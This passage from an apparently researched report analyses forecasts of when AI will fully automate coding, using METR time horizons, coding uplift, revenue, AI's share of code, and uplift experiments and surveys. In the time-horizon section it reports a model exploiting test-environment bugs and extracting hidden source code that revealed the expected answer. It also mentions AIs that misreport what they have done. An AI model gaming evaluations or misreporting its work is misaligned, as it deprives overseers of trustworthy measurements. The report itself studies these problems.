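The definitions do not mention structuring code. This work probably counts as coding, because a lab's engineers do it now and it doesn't involve choosing experiments. If so, an AI that wrote good code but could not keep a codebase organized could not replace them.

The present-day test might not reveal the failure, though, because nobody has said how long the test lasts. Suppose the AIs in the example start at 110 units a month, but their output falls by 2% every month as the codebase becomes harder to change, while the engineers would have stayed at 100. The AIs' monthly output drops below the engineers' in the sixth month. The AIs would pass a three-month test but fail a twelve-month one, because over the full year they produce 1,184 units against the engineers' 1,200.

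Greenblatt calls good judgment in this kind of work "SWE taste" (software engineering taste). In his experience, a lack of it is often the main thing holding AIs back when a task is not fully specified, and it limits the quality of their code even when the task is fully specified. He thinks AIs' taste and judgment are improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. If so, counting code structure as coding could delay the AC considerably, even if AIs were already excellent at writing code.

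### The missing managers

A reader of the April update objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that no company faces the choice in the layoff wording. The reader argued that either option would probably ruin a company, so imagining the two outcomes would not settle a dispute about whether an AC had arrived. The reader also thought the wording could refer to anything from a layoff that would be catastrophic to one that had already happened because the engineers were no longer worth paying. One of the forecasters acknowledged the weaknesses, asked "got a better idea?", and said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

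The wording is clearer than the reader suggested, because it compares two losses and does not require either to be small. The example lab meets it even though either loss would be disastrous. But the lab can observe only the 300 units it produces with people and AIs together. It would have to guess the 100 and 110 units it would produce with only one or the other.

Another reader proposed comparing a lab's spending on AI with its payroll, since labor laws and other complications make layoffs a poor measure. Spending is easier to observe, but it would not show whether AIs could work alone. In the example, AI adds 200 units to the engineers' output, and a lab would pay a lot for that even if the AIs were useless by themselves.

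A programmer who plans a component and asks an AI to build it works differently from a manager who asks for a change and leaves all the planning to the AI. The reader who pointed out that multiplying zero programmers gives zero thought that managers who understand code might soon be able to work the second way, but asked where a company without coders would get such managers.

An analysis that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in June identified three parts of software engineering that are hard to automate: deciding what to build, verifying and being accountable for the result, and the deep understanding that both require. Willison found that AI helped him with deciding and verifying, but that his value still depended on his understanding. A lab that dismissed its engineers would lose much of what they knew about its code, unless the AIs or the remaining researchers knew it too.

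The lab would also have to trust its AIs' work. Halstead thinks it plausible that "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether AIs reason soundly and do what people intend, will be what delays the AC. An AI that writes excellent code but sometimes misreports what it has done needs a reviewer, and a lab without engineers would have to give that job to its researchers.

The present-day test partly accounts for this, because it measures how fast the whole lab works. If researchers spent half the week writing specifications and checking code, their own work would suffer, and the AI would have to make up the lost time to pass. But those researchers learned to program while people still wrote code. An AI could pass with their help and still leave the lab unable to direct it after they retired.

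## How forecasters put a date on the Automated Coder

To predict when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, a forecaster needs a measurable quantity that grows as AI gets better at coding, an estimate of how fast it grows, and a guess at its value when AC arrives. The AI Futures Project has used three such quantities: METR's time horizon, coding uplift, and the revenue of the leading AI company.

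The project's full model converts each of them to effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that trains an equally good AI with half the computing power doubles effective compute. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an AC requires, and the model calculates when a lab will have that much. The project's website now displays this scale as scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. In August 2026 the score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project admits that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught".

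### Time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Researchers at METR timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most models attempted each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

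chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which makes *k* about 1.15. On that curve, the model would complete a four-hour task about 14% of the time.

The 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is slightly more than tripling each year. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that growth since 2024 has been about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

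Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described how quickly growth in time horizons overtook one of her forecasts. In January, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than twelve, which is over a year of progress at four months per doubling. Metavert lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

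The interval is so wide because METR has few very long tasks, and the best models complete most of the ones it has. Long tasks are also expensive to time, because timing a one-month task means paying a skilled person for a month, or several people if the times vary much. METR therefore often estimates the human time for its longest tasks instead of measuring it.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities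 were also getting harder to measure.

Time horizons might not measure difficulty evenly, even when they are estimated precisely. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth before 2025 may come from this range, where difficulty barely rises with task length. The growth since then is in a range where the relation is close to linear, so it is harder to attribute to an uneven scale.

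AI may also do worse on work inside a lab than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay the forecast date by about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. The delay would be longer if internal time horizons grow more slowly, as Naam found that OpenAI's did between June and October.

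The level the trend has to reach for AC is even less clear than where it is now. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. METR's tasks are separate jobs, while a coding staff maintains the same codebase for years and has to deal with whatever comes up. An AI could succeed at 80% of very long tasks and still fail at one kind of work that the lab needs.

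Kokotajlo's requirement of one year and Lifland's of 125 years, from the previous section, are about seven doublings apart. On an exponential trend with four months per doubling, their dates are 28 months apart even if they agree about everything else. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the gap shrinks, but then the date depends on how quickly the doublings shorten. Kwa reports in a note for METR that changing this one setting in the AI Futures Model could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

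### Coding uplift

Partly for these reasons, the AI Futures Project made coding uplift its preferred method in August 2026. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides. The simplest version of the method assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is *u* now and the doubling time is *T* months, then after *t* months

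uplift − 1 = (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*T*)

AC arrives when uplift reaches some value *U*. Setting the left side to *U* − 1 and solving for *t* gives

months to AC = *T* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

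| Inputs | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| 32x at AC instead of 20x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x now instead of 2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x now instead of 2x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 | November 2027 |

The values of 1.2x and 4x for today's uplift come from an experiment and a survey of Anthropic's staff, so existing estimates of how useful AI is do differ this much. Switching from one value to the other changes the forecast date by 20 months, while raising the threshold from 20x to 32x changes it by less than four months. An error in today's uplift matters most when the uplift is small, because going from 1.1x to 1.2x doubles the extra speed.

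The threshold has a small effect in the table because its range is narrow, and the range is narrow because it comes from the forecasters' own model. In the formula itself, doubling the extra speed required at AC delays the date by exactly as much as halving the extra speed today. The full AI Futures Model gives a median of 32x, but the forecasters chose lower values for the simple version because the full one ignores the possibility that AIs do some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

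The lab in the previous section produces 300 units with people and AIs together and 100 with people alone. That is an uplift of only 3x, yet the lab meets the definition of AC. With *U* = 3 and Kokotajlo's other inputs, AC would arrive in five months, in January 2027. Requiring an uplift of 32x instead of 3x delays AC by 20 months, which is as much as the whole disagreement about today's uplift shifts the date.

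The right threshold depends on how uneven AI's abilities are. In that lab, the work that is hard for AIs takes up slightly more than half of the engineers' time. For the lab to have a 20x uplift when its AIs first match its engineers, that work would have to take up only about a twentieth of the engineers' time. This might be true, since AIs already do much routine coding, but a survey of current uplift cannot show whether it is.

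The inputs are also correlated, because anyone who believes the staff surveys will probably accept the faster growth in them too. With a current uplift of 4x and a doubling time of 3.5 months, AC is only nine months away. If staff overestimate their uplift by a constant proportion, the growth rate may be roughly right even though the level is wrong.

The full model drops the assumption of a constant doubling time. In it, the share of coding tasks that AIs can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%. (If it leveled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important task.) Extra speed then grows roughly exponentially while AC is far away, and faster than that as AC gets closer. The forecasters enter today's uplift, its growth rate and how difficulty varies across tasks, and the model calculates how capable an AC must be. They don't have to choose an uplift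 for AC, but they still make the assumption about unevenness when they enter how difficulty varies.

### Revenue

The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters fit an exponential relation between ECI scores and the company's annualized revenue, then guess how much revenue it would have when it first achieves AC. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which is about a year of progress. They expect growth to slow soon, and use a median estimate of five to seven times a year for the current rate.

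At those rates, a tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months. If two people's guesses about revenue at AC differed by a factor of ten, their dates for AC would differ by more than a year.

Using ECI instead of the calendar lets the forecast change if fewer data centers slow AI progress or AI research speeds it up. Revenue depends partly on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers and how much it profits from that computing power. A company could double its sales by serving its existing model to more people, without coming any closer to AC. The forecasters give uplift the most weight. They think its value at AC is clearer than that of revenue or time horizon, and that its growth is closer to exponential than time horizon's. But they note that time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does.

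Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date, since he had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results. This agreement is some evidence that the date does not depend on one bad proxy. However, the same person chose every threshold, probably with some idea of when AC would arrive, and all three methods use the same estimates of how effective compute will grow. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unintentionally favored their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

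### How the forecasts moved

When the AI Futures Project introduced the Automated Coder (AC) milestone in December 2025, its new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. Much of the difference came from assuming less help from AI before that point. By August 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast most of the way back to the earlier date.

The December and April columns below show the single median that the AI Futures Project gave for each forecaster in April 2026. For August, the forecasters' overall judgments can be separated from the model's output. The ranges come from the update by Lifland and colleagues and run from the date by which the forecaster saw a 10% chance of AC to the date by which they saw a 90% chance.

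| Forecaster | December 2025 median | April 2026 median | August 2026, model output | August 2026, overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Median about December 2027 | Median November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Median before January 2030 | Median January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| Halstead | – | – | 70% by January 2030, nearly 90% by January 2035 | Median January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

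Better results on METR's tasks caused much of the change in April. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him and not because of any new measurement of the required horizon. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings AC about six months closer.

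In August, Kokotajlo set his date for the Automated Coder one month earlier than the model's output. He had compared real events with the *AI 2027* story and judged that they were unfolding at about 75% of the story's pace, which would put the Automated Coder's arrival in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would put it in early 2028.

Lifland moved his date later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had done the same for the superhuman coder, choosing 2030 when his model gave December 2028, and he thought his caution had looked right since. Halstead also found the model overconfident and lowered its probabilities from 70% to 60% and from 90% to 80%. These adjustments make a large difference late in the forecast. Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070, while Kokotajlo's equivalent date was April 2030.

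The columns are not perfectly comparable, because only in August did the forecasters specify that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, they had not made clear whether they were allowing for governments or companies to slow it down. Some forecasts made before August may therefore give later dates for reasons unrelated to coding.

### The November update

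Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7x by November.

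The update covers SAR in much more detail than AC, most likely because METR had estimated the overall pace of AI progress, which depends on choosing good experiments as well as on coding. SAR is also the milestone at which a lab could hand its research over to AI, and the forecasters argued that companies were not on track to make such a system safe.

A SAR has to meet the requirements for an AC, so a forecast for SAR still limits how late the forecast for AC can be. If SAR arrives in 2027, AC arrives that year or earlier. In August, Lifland's median for AC was January 2030, so his new view of SAR implies that he moved his AC median at least two years earlier in under three months.

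The forecasters used several methods, and most of their results fall in 2027.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that lab staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
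| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't account for automation speeding up progress further, so they could give dates that are too late. But the second relies on staff reports, which may exaggerate uplift.

The last method needs more caution because it keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, so the forecast comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. If the model failed to predict the acceleration because of a structural mistake, the remaining runs contain the same mistake. The forecast also depends on recent history, and it moves later if the runs must match an acceleration of 1.2x in May as well.

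Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions. First among their leading candidates was an explanation concerning coding near the AC level. The formula for coding labor in the previous section gives some idea of why small errors there could matter. If AIs do a fraction *f* of the tasks at no cost, cannot do the rest, and all the engineers move to what remains, the formula becomes

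coding uplift = (1 − *f*)^(−3/2)

Uplift is then 2.8x when AIs can do half the tasks, 11x at 80% and 32x at 90%. A forecaster who thinks AIs can do 80% of the tasks when they can do 90% would therefore underestimate uplift by a factor of almost three. In the real model AIs do not work for free, but uplift still climbs steeply as the share of tasks they can do nears 100%.

The update only partly persuaded some readers. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that extra computing power for experiments was a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the figure of 1.7x is too high. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 40% of the increase instead of 80%, AI alone would make progress about 1.36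 times as fast, which is much less surprising under the August model. Tadepalli also doubted that a SAR would lead quickly to AI that surpasses experts in every field, but this does not affect the date of AC.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, has no coding milestone at all. It has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and follows the fraction of AI research tasks that AIs can do:

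*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*½ / *E*)^*v*)

*E* is effective compute, *E*½ is the amount at which AIs can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly gains in ability turn into automation. People do only the tasks that AIs cannot, so each remaining task gets more human labor. Research output is

(*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*

where *L* is human labor, *C* is computing power, and the exponents set how much each contributes. Research makes algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute and lets AIs do more of the tasks. The model also includes a setting for how much harder algorithms become to improve as they get better.

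Kwa's median forecast is that automation will exceed 99% in late 2032, although he gives mid-2032 elsewhere in the same note. A rough calculation with values from the middle of his ranges shows where such a date comes from. In January 2026 AIs could do 37.5% of the tasks, and raising automation from 50% to 73% took a 17-fold increase in effective compute. Going from 37.5% to 99% then requires about two million times as much effective compute. If algorithms become five times as efficient each year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, the two-million-fold increase takes 5.7 years, until the second half of 2031. The simulations probably reach 99% later because Kwa assumes that staff and computing power grow more slowly after 2029.

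By the same calculation, AIs reach 90% in only three years, at the start of 2029. Going from 90% to 99% takes almost as long again. So although the model doesn't require a definition of AC, the date it gives depends heavily on the choice of 99%.

This percentage is the share of tasks automated across all of AI research, with coding and early research taste combined, not the share of code that AI writes. At 99%, a lab's staff would concentrate on the remaining 1% of tasks, and each would get 100 times as much human labor as before. Research would still stop if all the staff left, because in the model no task can substitute for another and automation never reaches 100%. By Cotra's milestones, such a lab would not have reached adequacy, let alone parity, which AC roughly requires.

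Kwa still treats the result as a rough forecast for the Automated Coder or the superhuman AI researcher, and he deliberately chose several conservative assumptions. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests Kwa's dates may be too late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Diminishing returns are one of the two biggest causes of delay in Kwa's model. If effective compute grew 169-fold a year, which is twice as fast as 13-fold on a logarithmic scale, the rough calculation would give 99% automation in late 2028. That date assumes the whole field moves as fast as one company, whose pace was measured mostly by benchmarks.

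An AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x is also hard to explain with the model. Kwa's highest value for *α*, the contribution of labor, is 0.35. At that value, automating half of all research tasks raises research output by a factor of only 2^0.35, or about 1.27. For a factor of 1.7, AIs would have to do about 78% of the tasks. Kwa estimated 25% to 50% for January 2026, and the model can reach 78% by November only if almost every input is near the fast end of its range. Either AI caused less of the acceleration at Anthropic than METR later guessed, or labor matters more to AI research than Kwa assumed.

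## Share of code, amount of code and speed of work

Executives at AI labs usually describe the automation of coding by the share of code that AI writes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known prediction of this kind at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to decide what to build, choose the overall design, make the code work with other people's, and judge whether it was secure.

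The prediction became stronger as it spread. Fortune (2025) left out the "may" in a photo caption and took Amodei to mean 90% of "all the code produced", though he had not said whose code he meant.

### Whether the prediction came true

The six months ended in September 2025. Soon afterward, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this, estimating that only a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the company average was about 50%. This outside estimate was based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

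The 50% refers to merged code, which is code the company has accepted into a shared codebase. Much of the code researchers write, such as a script that runs once to draw a graph, is never merged. Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90% than 50% if all code that was at all useful is counted.

The claims were higher by January 2026. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote that he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. He said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, gave a lower but better-defined figure of more than 80% of merged lines. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its system for tracing lines to Claude misses some, and the remaining lines include files that other programs generate.

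The table adds Google's figure and a survey by the software company Sonar, both from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

| Who gave the figure | AI's share | Which code counts |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, on Anthropic in October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines |
| Cherny, on Anthropic in January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Not specified |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged lines that it can trace to Claude |
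| Anthropic's leaders | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experimental code |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% (50% the previous fall) | New code that AI generated, subject to engineers' approval |
| Sonar's survey of 1,149 professionals, for 2025 | 42% on average | Code that AI generated or "significantly assisted", by respondents' own estimates |

The prediction came roughly true for Anthropic, but late. Redwood expected AI to reach 90%, by a reasonable measure, between December 2025 and June 2026 (9 to 15 months after Amodei spoke). The May figure fits that fairly well. The prediction was wrong for software in general. Another article in Fortune (2026) put the share in most other businesses at about 20% to 40%.

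None of these figures comes with a rule for counting AI-written code that a person later edits. If an AI writes 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 20 of them, the AI's share is 100% before the edit and 80% after. If the engineer instead tells the AI how to rewrite those 20 lines, its share stays at 100%. An engineer who works like Cherny would therefore report the same share whether he accepted the AI's first draft or dictated every correction.

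### Writing every line without making the decisions

If the researcher who wanted to move mathematical text to the end of training made every decision about structure and experiment design but had an AI write all the code, AI's share of the code would be 100%.

Compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a processor, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, but programmers are still needed to write the source code. Amodei made a related point in September 2025, when he complained that people thought his prediction had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". The prediction did not imply such layoffs.

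AI's share can also rise without engineers writing any less. Suppose an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a day by hand while AI adds 900 lines of dashboards and other conveniences. AI now writes 90% of the code. If each of its lines is worth a tenth as much as one of hers, the day's code is worth 190 of her lines instead of 100, an uplift of 1.9x. If the lines are equally valuable, the uplift is 10x.

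Redwood guessed that if AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, the uplift would be less than 2x, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader of Redwood's post expected at least 4x. The reader argued that engineers at good companies check what they merge, so Redwood could be right only if the quality of merged code had fallen a long way. But well-written code can still have little value, so careful checking doesn't show which estimate is right.

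### Eight times as much code

AI's share of the code cannot exceed 100%, but the amount of code can keep growing. At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per person per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic attributes the increase to "the typical engineer", but the figure is an average, so a few very productive people could account for much of the increase. The company says 8x almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

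Other counts have grown even faster. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated over 50 times as many output tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025. This increase does not show that OpenAI's research was moving 50 times faster.

In a note for METR in July 2026, Kwa tried to work out how much more research the eightfold increase in code might represent. He started with a standard formula from economics:

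research output = code^*β* × non-code^(1−*β*)

Here *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. "Non-code" covers everything else they produce, such as ideas, experiments and written results. If both quantities start at 1, research output also starts at 1. If code then rises to 8 and non-code output stays the same, research output becomes

8^*β* × 1^(1−*β*) = 8^*β*

The gain is about 2.8x when *β* is 0.5 and 1.7x when it is 0.25. Kwa used 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he acknowledged that a more thorough analysis should vary it. He concluded that AI coding agents had probably more than doubled researchers' output, but in this formula that requires *β* to be above one third.

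Kwa's formula gives a gain of 2.8x, whereas instant coding only doubled the speed of the ten-week experiment in the first section. The results differ because the earlier calculation assumed a fixed project, while the formula allows extra code to partly replace other work. For example, a researcher could test many orderings of the data instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

Sometimes code can't replace other work, and researchers need the two in fixed proportion, like left and right shoes. If they then produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, the extra code is useless and research output doesn't rise. They would do better to spend the time they save on other work. If they used to spend half their time coding and coding becomes instant, they can do twice as much other work, which requires twice as much code. Research output and code both double. Code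 at Anthropic had risen eightfold, so Kwa ruled out a strict bottleneck of this kind there. This assumes that researchers write only code that helps their research. The bottleneck could just as well be real and much of the new code unnecessary.

Kwa also tried cases in between by varying the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace the other. An elasticity of 0 means a strict bottleneck, and 1 gives the formula above. Every row below uses a *β* of 0.5 and an eightfold rise in code output.

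| Elasticity | Speed of coding per hour | Time now spent coding | Researchers' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Researchers spend less time coding when code is a poor replacement for other work, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much. If code is a good replacement, they code nearly all day and need less speed. The two effects almost cancel, so the last column hardly changes. This is partly luck, because they cancel best when code output rises by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to eight.

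The second column, however, varies widely. Even without the first row, which Kwa considered implausible, an eightfold rise in code is compatible with a coding uplift of anywhere from 4x to 23x. The AI Futures Project extrapolates coding uplift to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, but the amount of code alone does little to narrow that uplift down.

### Whether the extra code is worth as much

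All the figures in the table also assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Kwa gave several reasons to doubt this, including that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the data came from only 10 people and the true factor could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing 8 by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, which gives a gain of 2.1x at *β* = 0.5. AI may also help most with code that matters least. Kwa's estimate falls to 2.3–2.7x if he allows only for this second effect, and to 1.8–2.1x if he allows for both.

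People also write things with AI that they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how the tasks in a project depend on each other and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Some people may spend more time coding because AI has made it more fun.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agreed that a gain of 2x was plausible but thought Kwa relied too much on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of what remains after adjusting for length has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code, and the formula gives a gain of 1.6x.

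Kwa answers the first part of this well. Output more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so wordier code cannot explain much of it. His answer to the second part is weaker, because easier coding also makes it easier to take on unnecessary projects.

Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5x. It could be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, his basic result would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x. These estimates are for researchers. The lab's overall pace also depends on computing power, and Mowshowitz reports that METR later estimated this pace had roughly doubled.

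There is good evidence from ordinary companies that more code does not bring an equal increase in finished software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but output rose by less. With AI agents, the reason was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Anthropic also says human review has become a bottleneck.

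### Experiments on speed

The most direct way to measure uplift is to time people with and without AI. Willison describes how METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took longer with AI, even though the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

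METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The last column converts the results into uplift. For example, a task that takes 18% less time has an uplift of 1 / 0.82, or 1.22x.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
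| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

METR considers the later results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to give up AI on half their tasks, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

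A few such tasks can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, an uplift of 1.9x. If she keeps the tenth task out of the experiment, the experiment will show no uplift.

Other problems could bias the results in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed with AI, and the results would overstate uplift if developers saved time by doing worse work. Neither experiment took place in an AI lab, where the models are newer and the staff use them constantly.

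METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of selected tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

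This is the speedup from replacing one AI with another, and the speedup over using no AI could be much larger. On the other hand, the task had a clear numerical goal that AI could work toward by trial and error. The same people might gain less from the newer model on work where nobody can immediately measure success.

### Surveys of staff

Surveys give higher figures than experiments. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported a 3x speedup. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording.

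The gap probably comes from the tasks people have in mind. A researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken her two weeks by hand. She has saved two weeks only if she would have built it anyway, and it may add little to her project. METR therefore thinks changes in value are closer to what matters for AI research, although people find them harder to estimate.

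Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven respondents reported gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first experiment. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

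Anthropic's surveys cover the people whose uplift matters most here, but are less detailed. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. In a larger poll in March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

This poll asked about projects that staff would have worked on regardless, which should exclude most of the unnecessary dashboards. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Staff at an AI company may also be inclined to think well of its product. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that an earlier survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic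 framed the questions. METR recommends also asking managers, who may judge the value of other people's work more objectively.

### Estimating the hours behind finished code

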